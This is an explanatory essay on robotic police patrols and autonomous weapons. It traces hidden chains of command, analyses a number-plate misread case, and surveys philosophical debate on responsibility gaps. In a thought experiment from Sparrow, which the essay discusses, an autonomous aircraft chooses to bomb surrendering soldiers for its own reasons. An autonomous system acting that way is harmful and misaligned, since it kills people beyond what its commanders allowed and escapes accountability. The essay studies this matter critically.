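# Robotic Patrols and Hidden Chains of Command in Policing and Military Force

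## How orders reach a patrolling robot

A robotic patrol is a ground robot, driverless vehicle or drone that watches or guards an area, following instructions that people set in advance or send from a distance. Police forces use them to film streets, read number plates and look over the scene of an emergency before officers arrive. Armies use related machines to search for mines, observe territory and fire on targets. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari define a robot broadly as a mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result.

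In a police force or an army, the chain of command is the line of people through whom authority passes, from the one who decides to the one who acts. An order is any instruction that a person or machine carries out, including standing orders, such as a route, a threshold, a watch list or a target rule that someone set beforehand. On a human patrol, the last person in the chain meets the public face to face. A robotic patrol removes that person from the street, at least until someone sends officers. The robot still follows orders, but many of them are software settings that someone may have chosen months before the encounter.

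This raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether anyone is responsible when such a patrol does harm, and the second is whether the person harmed, a court or a legislature can find out who. Someone may be clearly responsible even though nobody outside the force can identify them.

### What identifies a human patrol

An officer on foot patrol can be traced in several ways. The duty roster links the officer's badge number to a name. A written order or shift briefing sets the beat, the radio log records the time of each call, and a named sergeant supervises the shift. A complainant who has one of these details, usually the badge number, can ask the force to use the others to trace the chain of command.

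The Council of Europe's *Recommendation Rec(2001)10* (2001), a code of ethics for European police, makes this practice a principle. It says that the public should normally be able to recognise uniformed police easily, and that officers of every rank are personally responsible for their actions and for the orders they give to subordinates. The chain of command should also be clear enough that it is always possible to establish which superior is ultimately responsible. A narrower rule in the U.S. Code, *Support of Federal authorities in response to civil disturbances*, requires soldiers and federal law enforcement personnel who support federal authorities at a civil disturbance to visibly display their name or another unique identifier, along with the name of the organisation that employs them, subject to an exception.

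In practice, human officers are often hard to identify. Democracy Forward's *DF FTCA Officer Identification Guide* (2026) warns that no single nationwide rule in the United States guarantees that an officer will give a name on demand, and that masks and missing identifiers have become common in immigration enforcement. People then have to rely on agency markings, unit patches, vehicles and whoever the officer appears to report to. A masked officer can therefore be harder to trace than a robot with a good log, so a fair comparison is between robotic patrols and human patrols as they actually operate, including masked ones. An essay from CNAS (2026), an American think tank, supports badge numbers or other unique identifiers in place of names, because a number lets a complaint proceed without exposing the officer to harassment.

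### The orders behind a robotic patrol

The first order is the decision to acquire the robot, which may be made without a public vote. Isaacs and colleagues note that the New York City Police Department acquired two models of patrol robot with money from property that police had seized (civil asset forfeiture), so it needed no appropriation from the City Council. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office received its driverless patrol vehicle as a gift from a non-profit called Policing Lab, according to WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026).

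Somebody in the force then sets a use policy, which covers what the robot is for, who may send it out, how long the force keeps the recordings, and who must check an alert before anyone acts on it. Isaacs and colleagues find that agencies often fail to disclose basic facts such as how much data they retain and which offences they use a technology to investigate.

Someone then draws the robot's route, which determines whose streets its cameras cover. Policing Lab plans to confine the Miami-Dade vehicle to predetermined routes inside a geofence, a boundary that exists only in the vehicle's software. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream video to the department's crime centre. Isaacs and colleagues want elected lawmakers to decide whose streets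 are covered, because police tend to deploy surveillance technology disproportionately in poorer neighbourhoods and communities of colour.

Watch lists and alert thresholds determine what the robot reports. A watch list holds the plates or faces that the software looks for. A threshold sets how close a match must be, or how long a condition must last, before an alert goes out. Isaacs and colleagues, for example, imagine a robot that tickets a car in a no-standing zone only after fifteen minutes. Other rules are much looser. Alvarez (2026), in *Redmond Police secretly implemented AI mass surveillance*, a sharply critical article in a small local outlet, describes camera software in Redmond, Washington, that lets a user write a rule such as "person in blue coat" and receive an alert for anyone who fits. Alvarez does not show that Redmond's police wrote that particular rule, and the cameras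 there are mounted on poles, not robots, but the same kind of rule would work on a robot. Whoever writes it orders a watch on every passer-by in a blue coat, and those people will not be told.

During a patrol, a remote operator may watch the video and take over the controls, and this person may not work for the robot's owner. WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* reports that apartment complexes in the Georgia county own and operate the robots, and that police staff can open the live feeds during qualifying emergency calls. The department says that policy and audit procedures govern each access. An outsider tracing an order there would have to look at a landlord and a security supplier as well as the police.

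The last steps are the response to an alert and any use of force, both usually carried out by human officers. The usual example of an exception is Dallas in July 2016, when the police chief, David Brown, decided to end a standoff with a gunman who had killed five officers, and his force detonated a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot. That chain of command was short and the public knew who headed it, but other chains could be longer or less public. Isaacs and colleagues point out that when a robot relays the scene, several people at a distance can take part in a decision to use force, which may weaken each one's sense of personal responsibility. They add that a calmer group might also make better decisions, and that there is too little research to know.

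### Degrees of human involvement

A person's role at the moment of action varies from machine to machine. Under remote control, an operator directs the robot's movements, perhaps helped by software that stops it before it hits a wall. Under human approval, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the operator approves. Under human supervision with a veto, the machine acts unless the operator stops it, so a distracted or overloaded operator in effect consents. A machine that acts without a human needs no further input once somebody has defined its mission.

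These labels fit tasks better than they fit machines. Isaacs and colleagues observe that an operator may steer a robot by hand in one case, supervise its navigation in another and let it patrol alone in a third. A driverless patrol car can steer and flag license plates without human involvement even if its owners require human approval before anyone stops a driver. It is therefore more useful to ask which label fits the particular act that did the harm than whether the car is "autonomous".

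A 2026 opinion piece in the Observer asserts that wherever police and security robots work, robots observe and humans decide. It gives examples from Dubai, China, Britain and the United States, but no survey. Even if the claim is right about force, it leaves out the standing orders, in which a person has already decided what the robot will look for and where. It also assumes that the human makes a real decision. In *Policing Police Robots*, Joh (2016) doubts this, because an officer who must approve a machine's conclusion may be unable to judge it. The process behind the conclusion may be unintelligible even to someone who can read the source code. She adds that when one person oversees dozens of robots, human involvement may shrink to a veto or disappear. Simple arithmetic supports her last point, since a supervisor of thirty robots that each raise four alerts an hour would have thirty seconds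 for each alert, even without breaks.

The degree of human involvement also affects whom an investigator should look for after an accident. The most important person to identify is probably the operator if the robot was under remote control, but if no human took part, it is whoever wrote the rule or set the route, who may since have changed jobs.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

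In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes a loose sense of accountability, a virtue for which people praise officials, from a strict one, a mechanism by which an institution can call an official to answer. A police chief may be open and conscientious even if no institution has the power to summon her.

Accountability as a mechanism is the more useful notion here, and *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it exactly. An actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can be very effective in securing redress. A person who gives an account only when it suits them, or to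 nobody in particular, does not meet the definition.

Publishing information is therefore not enough for accountability. The police in Chula Vista, California, put maps of their drone flights online, which Isaacs and colleagues praise as exceptional. The maps help a forum ask good questions, but Bovens would count them only as transparency until some forum has the right to ask. He separates control from accountability on similar grounds. A commander who can redirect a robot at will controls it, but may never have to justify its use to anyone.

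A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they deserve blame or credit for it. Philosophers disagree over whether machines can produce a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the conditions for blame. Legal liability means that the law imposes a consequence on someone, such as damages or a criminal penalty.

Accountability, liability and personal responsibility can each be present without the others. A minister who answers to parliament for a blunder by a junior official she has never met is accountable but hardly to blame. A city that pays compensation for what its staff did collectively is liable, but if it settles early, nobody has to explain what happened and no individual is found at fault, so there is little accountability. An officer in a mask who beats a bystander is plainly responsible, but no forum can question him if it cannot identify him.

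Under American law, an officer may also be to blame and still owe nothing. Qualified immunity protects officials from liability unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which Isaacs and colleagues say requires, in practice, a precedent with nearly identical facts. They cite a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had forbidden releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the court held that this did not clearly establish the rule for someone sitting. Isaacs and colleagues expect the doctrine to block many claims involving patrol robots, because the robots will keep creating situations that no court has considered.

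Large organisations also make it hard to trace responsibility, which Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. Many people handle each policy, and people leave before their ideas take effect. The result is an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the organisation itself to account, or call its head to answer for everyone below. It can make any one member answer for the whole, which most people consider unfair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by his or her own contribution, which is the fairest approach but needs the most information. Proceeding against the organisation avoids the work of identifying individuals and may satisfy a victim, but it doesn't establish who gave the order.

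### Hidden chains of command

A chain of command is hidden when an affected person, a court or a legislature cannot identify its members. "Hidden chain of command" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term in law or political science. A chain can be hidden in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The chain of command behind a robot's action may be unrecorded. Someone may have lowered a threshold in software that kept only the new value, or two officers may each have assumed that checking was the other's job. Nobody need have meant to hide anything, and a court with full powers of disclosure would still find no record. The remedy is to make a record at the time, for instance by requiring a digital signature on each order.

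The chain of command may instead be recorded but closed to outsiders. WLRN reports that the Miami-Dade vehicle will store its patrol routes, video and alerts, but storing them does not determine who may see them. According to Isaacs and colleagues, many American agencies refuse to disclose even the general locations of their surveillance technology. Getting access to such records requires a right of access and someone with the standing to use it.

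In some cases, somebody has deliberately disguised the chain of command, so that the record names the wrong person or shows an innocent purpose. This is the worst case for an outsider, because seeing more of the record only turns up more false entries. An investigator needs evidence that the people in the chain did not produce or could not alter.

### A wrongly flagged number plate

In an invented case, a city's police run a driverless patrol car with a plate reader. Late one evening the reader misreads a 3 as an 8, and the result matches the plate of a stolen car. An operator in the control room looks at a blurred picture and presses "confirm". Minutes later officers stop an innocent driver at gunpoint. The city publishes its contracts and policies, but it treats routes and system data as confidential and releases them only if a court orders it to.

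| Decision | Who made it | When | Where the record is | Could the driver discover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the car | Police chief | 14 months before | Contract | Yes, on request |
| Issue a use policy that does not specify who compares the picture with the plate | Deputy chief | 12 months before | Policy manual | The policy, yes; the author of the omission, probably not |
| Accept the vendor's low match threshold | Systems administrator | 11 months before | Settings file, current value only | No |
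| List the stolen car's plate | Detective in another town | 6 days before | Shared police database | Only through a court |
| Choose the route and hours | Patrol lieutenant | 3 days before | Planning software | Only through a court |
| Confirm the alert | Control-room operator | 11.10 pm | Alert log, under a login that the whole shift shares | Only through a court, and then perhaps only the desk |
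| Order a high-risk stop | Dispatch sergeant | 11.12 pm | Radio recording | Only through a court |
| Draw guns and handcuff the driver | Two officers | 11.19 pm | Body cameras, stop report | Yes, from badge numbers at the scene |

The false alert has no row of its own because no person decided on it. It resulted from the threshold, the list and the poor light. The driver can identify the two officers, who had the least to do with the mistake, but has no way of reaching the administrator. The chain behind the threshold is unrecorded, while the one behind the route is recorded but closed. None of these orders was disguised. If a senior officer with a grudge had entered the driver's own plate under a false report of theft, the car would have read the plate correctly, the operator would have been right to confirm it, and the stop would have looked the same from the roadside.

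Something close to this happened in San Francisco on 30 March 2009, with a plate reader on an ordinary police car. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Ninth Circuit, 2014), the reader misread a 3 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus as a 7. Officer Esparza, in the camera car, could not make out the photograph and had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number in. The dispatcher replied that the plate was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Kim, who was nearby, saw that the first three characters on Green's plate matched. He waited behind her at a red light but never read the rest of the plate. At least four officers then pointed guns at her while Kim handcuffed her on her knees. By her account, the stop lasted up to twenty minutes. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*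 reports that she learned the reason when she overheard one officer ask another whether the digit was a seven.

San Francisco trained its officers to check every alert twice, by comparing the plate with the camera's reading and by confirming that the number was really wanted, but it had no policy on which officer should do so. The city argued that the officers in the camera car were responsible, while Green argued that the officer who made the stop was. A trial judge thought it reasonable for Kim to assume that Esparza had checked the plate. The Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment in 2014 because a jury could find the assumption unreasonable. It also held that it could not grant Kim immunity at that stage, and it sent the case back without deciding whether anyone was liable. The same court went further in a later case from Los Angeles, according to a San Francisco Police Department notice,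 *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops*. It held that good reason to think a car is stolen does not justify tactics of this kind unless there is also a specific reason to believe that the occupants are armed or dangerous.

Green's lawyers could reconstruct most of the chain because the main officers in it were named, had spoken on the radio and could testify. But the parties never agreed on how many officers had surrounded her. The first command was to raise her hands and get out, and the judges had to attribute it to "an unknown officer".

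## The philosophical arguments over who is responsible

The judges could not say who shouted the first command at Denise Green, but whoever did was responsible for it. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody would deserve the blame even if there were a complete record of events. Most of the philosophers who argue that machines create such gaps write about autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, find and attack targets without further human intervention. Their reasoning would also apply to an armed patrol robot and, with some changes, to an unarmed one.

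### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with the ordinary rules for blaming people when machines do harm. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With most machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who runs it on those terms accepts responsibility for the result. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is to blame, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Society then bears the loss.

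Matthias argues that machines that learn are creating a growing class of actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to steer. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the operator has given no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Machines that learn by trial and error while in use are bound to make errors, however careful the programmer. Matthias does not propose giving up these machines, because he considers doing so unrealistic.

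In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to war and draws a harsher conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction, but understood the situation and had its own reasons, perhaps that prisoners would be expensive to guard. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whether to try the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and finds no option satisfactory. The programmers built a system that was supposed to make its own decisions, the officer would take the blame for a decision he did not control, and nobody can sensibly punish the aircraft.

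He then adds a principle from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how wars may be fought. The least we owe an enemy, he argues, is that someone should accept responsibility for the decision to take his life. The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who that was and what the reasons were. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over it or could have foreseen it.
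2. When an autonomous weapon chooses its own target, neither its programmers nor its commander control or foresee the choice.
3. The weapon itself cannot deserve blame.
4. A weapon is permissible in war only if someone can answer for the deaths it typically causes.
5. Nobody may therefore use autonomous weapons.

How many machines these arguments cover depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow says that a missile that merely pursues its target without further guidance raises no questions beyond those other long-range weapons already raise. His argument applies only to machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. Matthias requires only that the machine's rules change while it is in use.

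Many robotic patrols do not meet even the lower standard. A patrol car that drives a preset route and raises an alert at a fixed threshold follows rules that a person could have inspected and changed. When it misreads a number plate, whoever accepted the threshold is much like the man with the candle. A robot that changed its own route based on where it had found offenders would be closer to the Mars vehicle. It might keep returning to a resident's street without anyone having decided that it should.

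### Control over a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) makes the most detailed argument against the claim that the commander lacks control. He first defines a responsibility gap more precisely than its proponents had. He assumes that an autonomous weapon is a "merely minimal agent", which can decide and act in a thin sense but cannot be responsible for anything. A responsibility gap exists if and only if such an agent does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. Himmelreich notes that this definition also covers harm done by animals, which makes him wonder whether gaps are as troubling as people suppose, but he accepts for the sake of argument that they are.

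Himmelreich then gives a sufficient condition for control. A commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave it, and in none in which she did not. If she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, she controls the bombing, although a machine carries it out. If she instead tells the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, she does not control whether it hits a particular vehicle, because in a similar situation it might have picked another one or none. She does control the broader outcome that either some target is bombed or none is, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

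Stated like that, the broader outcome sounds like something that would happen whatever the commander did. It is nontrivial only because it includes the deployment of the weapon, as Himmelreich acknowledges in a footnote. The commander really controls only whether to run the risk.

Himmelreich defends the view that this is enough with the example of a killer who holds two victims and uses a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer cannot control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich uses a second example to argue that responsibility does not depend on evil intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. She meant well and may deserve no blame, but she must still explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

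Himmelreich concedes more in this reply than he first appears to. He counts a duty to explain oneself as a form of responsibility, even where there is no blame. He also denies that the commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers. Three claims are in conflict: she did not control that bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers keep it and reject one of the other two. Some define control more loosely, and some accept moral luck, the idea that people can deserve blame for results beyond their control. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as most of us do with a drunk driver who could no longer brake in time. A defender of the responsibility gap must show that all these positions are mistaken.

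Sparrow could reply that the relatives of the dead soldiers want someone to answer for the killing, and that a commander who explains why she took a risk gives them less than that. This objection has some force, but it would apply equally to an artillery officer who shells a wood without knowing exactly who is in it, and Himmelreich quotes Sparrow as saying that responsibility for firing long-range artillery stays with the commanding officer. So the disagreement is over whether the aircraft's choice is its own in a way that a shell's path is not. Sparrow stipulates that it is. But a weapon that mistakes a white flag for a rifle barrel has not chosen to commit a war crime, though some machine may one day make choices of its own.

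A defender of the gap might argue that the commander could not have foreseen what the weapon would do. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people, that we should expect more foresight where the stakes are higher, and that armies will test such weapons and tell commanders how often they fail. He does not claim this is conclusive. A commander who knows that the weapon misidentifies one vehicle in two hundred may still not know that it treats people with raised hands as a threat. How much she ought to have known will depend on what the testers looked for and whether anyone told her the results.

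Himmelreich's simplifying assumption that each commander has a separate domain of control is a bigger difficulty for police patrols. In the invented case of the wrongly flagged number plate, the systems administrator could have prevented the stop by raising the threshold, and the lieutenant by choosing another route. The operator could have looked longer at the picture. None of them could have brought about the stop alone, so by Himmelreich's definition none clearly controlled it, and each controlled at most part of the risk. He leaves open what difference a complex organisation makes.

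### Knowingly deploying an unpredictable machine

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, begins with the people in such an organisation rather than with a single commander. He accepts that weapons that learn are less predictable than others but, unlike Matthias, denies that this excuses anyone from moral responsibility. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

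Matthias had partly anticipated this reply. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He says in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. But he considers this separate from responsibility for the executive's missed meeting, and he adds that there may have been no safer kind of lift to choose. So the two disagree mainly about whether blame for a risky decision extends to the harm that results from it. In everyday life it often does. If a wedding guest fires a pistol into the air and the bullet kills someone two streets away, we blame him for the death, although he had no idea where the bullet would land.

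Firing the pistol was reckless, but deploying a well-tested weapon might not be. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare the rare errors of such a weapon to the failure of a properly built bridge. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys the bridge, and the builders had reasonably decided not to prepare for such a storm, nobody may be at fault. Miller's reply works best when the decision to deploy was careless. When everyone took proper care, the result is more naturally called an accident, and the dispute moves to who decided what level of error was acceptable.

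Miller's account of shared responsibility relies on joint action. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video from several angles, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each person has a separate role, but they kill the man together and are jointly responsible for his death. The account is persuasive for a small crew with a common purpose. It is less clear that an administrator who accepted a vendor's default setting eleven months before an officer drew a gun was acting jointly with that officer in any ordinary sense. Miller could reply that institutions can assign duties in advance, so that whoever sets a threshold takes on a recognised share of responsibility for the results. Shared responsibility would then depend on whether the police force had assigned those duties.

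Someone can reject the responsibility gap and still oppose armed patrol robots. Miller treats control as a matter of degree, which depends on such things as the size of the warhead, how far the weapon can travel, whether civilians are nearby and whether it stops learning before a mission. He thinks a small autonomous weapon might be justified in a war of national survival, but he assumes that using autonomous lethal weapons for law enforcement in peacetime would be morally unacceptable. He also allows that a gap in legal responsibility may exist where there is no moral one.

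Few people think the weapon itself can deserve blame. Miller says that a robot has no intentions, only functional states like those of an immune system, and that nobody can punish it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, adds that it makes no sense to blame something that people's reactions cannot affect. The chapter leaves open whether future machines might be different. It describes a scientist who gradually replaces a person's cells with microchips over a month, without any loss of sensation. If that person could still feel pain, a robot might conceivably feel it one day too. A few philosophers would already hold machines responsible in proportion to their autonomy. In a police force, this would mainly benefit the people who bought the machine and wrote its rules.

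### Where the disagreements lie

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides use "responsibility" in different senses. Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with an individual's responsibility for what a machine has already done in use. Some critics reply that engineers have a duty to design machines safely, which is true but does not settle who is responsible for a particular death. A soldier is responsible for where he aims a rifle, even though its manufacturer is responsible if the barrel bursts. The division is less clear with an autonomous weapon, because engineers may make some of the decisions about targets while designing it.

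Philosophers' answers also tend to depend on what they compare the weapon to. Those who see it as a complicated rifle find no gap in responsibility, because somebody always uses a rifle, while those who see it as a soldier do find one, because a human soldier would have taken the blame and the machine cannot. Neither comparison fits very well. Sven Nyholm suggests instead that people and robots work together under human supervision, so the people who start and supervise the work are responsible for it. His view resembles Himmelreich's and has the same difficulty when the supervisor could not have known what the machine had learned.

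Others accept that there are gaps in responsibility but deny that they are new, since wars between human soldiers already leave many deaths that nobody answers for. This challenges the premise that a weapon is permissible only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Sparrow allows for accidents and for individual cases that nobody can resolve. He objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he includes anti-personnel mines among them. In a later article, *Robots and respect*, he concedes that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

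Philosophers also disagree about what would close a responsibility gap. One proposal is to make armies or manufacturers pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. This would compensate victims but would not identify who is to blame. John Danaher argues that people want someone to punish after a serious wrong, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no suitable person to punish. He calls this a retribution gap. Another proposal is to record everything a machine does. A good record can show what caused a death, but several people may have contributed without doing anything wrong, and somebody still has to judge their conduct.

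### Gaps that institutions create

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), regards the whole debate as a distraction from what commanders and institutions do. He argues that any accountability gap results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice, and that the technology does not make it inevitable. A commander who cannot understand how a weapon will behave in a given place may not lawfully or ethically use it there, and those who authorise it anyway are culpable. His reasoning here is close to Miller's, but he puts more weight on the temptation to escape blame. Layers of confidence scores and approvals can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and that they did not choose it.

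Filler's main example is the captain of an American warship who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently cause a collision. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because command carries responsibility whether or not she was on the bridge. The example shows only that an institution can always make someone answer by virtue of their office, which nobody in the debate has denied. Matthias and Sparrow are asking whether that person would *deserve* it. Filler partly answers this by saying that leaders lose their posts for failing to build crews that act responsibly without constant supervision, which is a fault of their own. But that would not cover a captain who had trained her crew well.

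He is more convincing about when the important decisions are made. When a machine acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, he says, the commander exercises judgement earlier, by setting limits on what it may attack and deciding where to use it. A commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. The same standard would require a police chief who accepts a patrol robot as a gift to find out how often it raises false alerts, and in whose neighbourhoods, before deploying it.

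Filler also separates accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. He expects automated systems to keep better records than soldiers do, because human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, and he thinks such records give institutions the evidence they need to call commanders to account. But institutions may not use that evidence. If gaps come from institutional choices, the institutions with the most to lose from a clear record also decide whether to keep it. Matthias now sees the problem in terms of power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

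### Many hands

Even if Himmelreich, Miller and Filler are right that somebody is always responsible, the problem of many hands remains. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase in 1980, writing about public officials.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difficulty of dividing responsibility among several people with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and another person had failed to check them. The ship was unstable to begin with, the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight, and the captain had no warning light to alert him to a problem. Several people were plainly at fault, but investigators struggled to establish how much each had contributed and how much blame each deserved.

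The chapter treats this as a problem of knowledge. Others think it goes deeper, because even someone who knew exactly what each person had done might find the organisation seriously at fault and every individual in it only slightly. This does not mean that responsibility disappears when many people share it. Ten people who each contribute to a death are not each one-tenth as guilty as a lone killer. But each can offer the excuse that someone else was supposed to check, as San Francisco's police did about each other's duties after the stop of Denise Green.

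Automation brings people who have never met into the chain. Filler describes how automation divides a decision to kill into collecting data, classifying a target, scoring that classification and making a final recommendation, so that everyone involved can think of themselves as a technical contributor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say afterwards who was responsible. Most of the people whose conduct mattered on the ferry worked for the same company or had built its ship, but the people behind a police robot may include a software vendor, a landlord and a detective in another town, each with separate records and separate lawyers.

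### Moral crumple zones

An outsider may also settle too quickly on one person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system's accident absorbs the blame, which protects the system and those who designed or bought it.

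In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) argues that it is unreasonable to blame a person for relying on a machine if the machine's error is practically impossible to detect. He gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which people blamed human beings for failing to respond properly when the aircraft's systems failed in ways that nobody had led them to expect. He adds that the motive for blaming them was often political convenience.

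The operator who pressed "confirm" in the number-plate case is in a similar position. An investigator who started from the alert log would reach him, or at least his desk, long before the administrator who accepted the low threshold. He may well deserve some blame, since he could have refused to confirm a plate he couldn't read. Miller holds that a person who supervises a weapon is responsible for failing to override it when required, but only if doing so was practically possible. If the force gave the operator thirty seconds for each alert, he had little chance to intervene, and most of the fault lies with whoever decided on the staffing.

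Requiring a human to approve each action can therefore produce a scapegoat rather than someone who is really responsible. Miller thinks that analysts can learn not to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, but he offers no evidence for this psychological claim. Sparrow doubts that human approval will last in any case, because autonomous weapons are attractive for their speed, and having a person approve their targets slows them down.

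Holland Michel defines a military's *accountability surface* as the degree to which it can hold the people involved in the use of force accountable for undue harm. The phrase comes from cybersecurity, where a system's "attack surface" is the extent to which it is open to hacking. He proposes asking whether each new tool enlarges or shrinks the accountability surface, rather than whether a weapon is autonomous and whether a human is involved. This question also applies to software that only supplies information, such as a program that detects vehicles in drone video. An error in such a program can lead a planner to misjudge a target's military value and a commander to attack it, although neither could have noticed the mistake. He also warns that adding more points of human involvement may make it harder to work out who was responsible.

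The accountability surface is a metaphor, and Holland Michel gives no method for measuring it. He expects automation to shrink it but supports this mostly with general reasoning. Still, the metaphor makes clear that a weapon could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but with anyone held accountable for fewer deaths. He also denies that existing military accountability works well enough to be the standard.

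### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that a system must meet to avoid these problems. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

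Suppose a drone guards a depot at night and follows anyone who climbs the fence. One night a trespasser falls and lies still, and the drone keeps circling him with its searchlight until morning. It has followed its instructions but failed the tracking condition, because the people who deployed it would have had an obvious reason to call an ambulance and the drone could not respond to that reason. Whether it also fails the tracing condition depends on the people involved. If a security manager knew that the drone could not recognise an injury, understood what might happen, and chose to use it without an attendant, the outcome traces back to him. If the supplier knew about the weakness but the manager didn't, and neither saw it as their concern, perhaps nobody meets the condition.

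Himmelreich uses "tracking" differently, to mean that an outcome depends on whether the commander gives an order. He points out that his account places its heaviest demands on the commander, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's places moral demands on the machine. Their account has a practical advantage for a patrol robot, because a buyer who follows it will look for a person who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. In many organisations, the people who understand a system do not have the authority to deploy it.

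But a chain can satisfy the tracing condition while remaining hidden from outsiders, because the condition requires that tracing be possible without specifying who must be able to do it. Suppose that the security manager signed a full account of the drone's weaknesses and locked it in his desk. He understood the system and knew that he was responsible, and someone with the key could trace the outcome to him in five minutes, but the injured man's family could not. The senior officer who enters an enemy's plate under a false report of theft is an even clearer case, because he understands exactly what the patrol car will do and intends it.

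Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later separated the problem into several gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), including one in culpability and another in public accountability. A society might close the first and leave the second open. To cover hidden chains of command, the tracing condition would have to include an outside body, such as a court or an inspector, with the power to follow the chain to its end.

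### Finding the person responsible

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame, from a case in which someone is to blame but cannot be identified. Its example of the latter is a man who steps in chewing gum and will never find out who dropped it. The arguments of Himmelreich, Miller and Filler address responsibility gaps. If they succeed completely, they show that some person or group must answer for what a machine did, but they don't help identify who that is.

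Sparrow's principle condemns any weapon that typically makes it impossible "to identify or hold individuals responsible" for the deaths it causes. His critics have concentrated on whether people can be held responsible, but the principle also requires that they can be identified. An army could accept everything Himmelreich says about the commander's control and still classify her name, her orders and the test results she read. Relatives of the dead soldiers would then be unable to question her, even though she would be answerable in principle.

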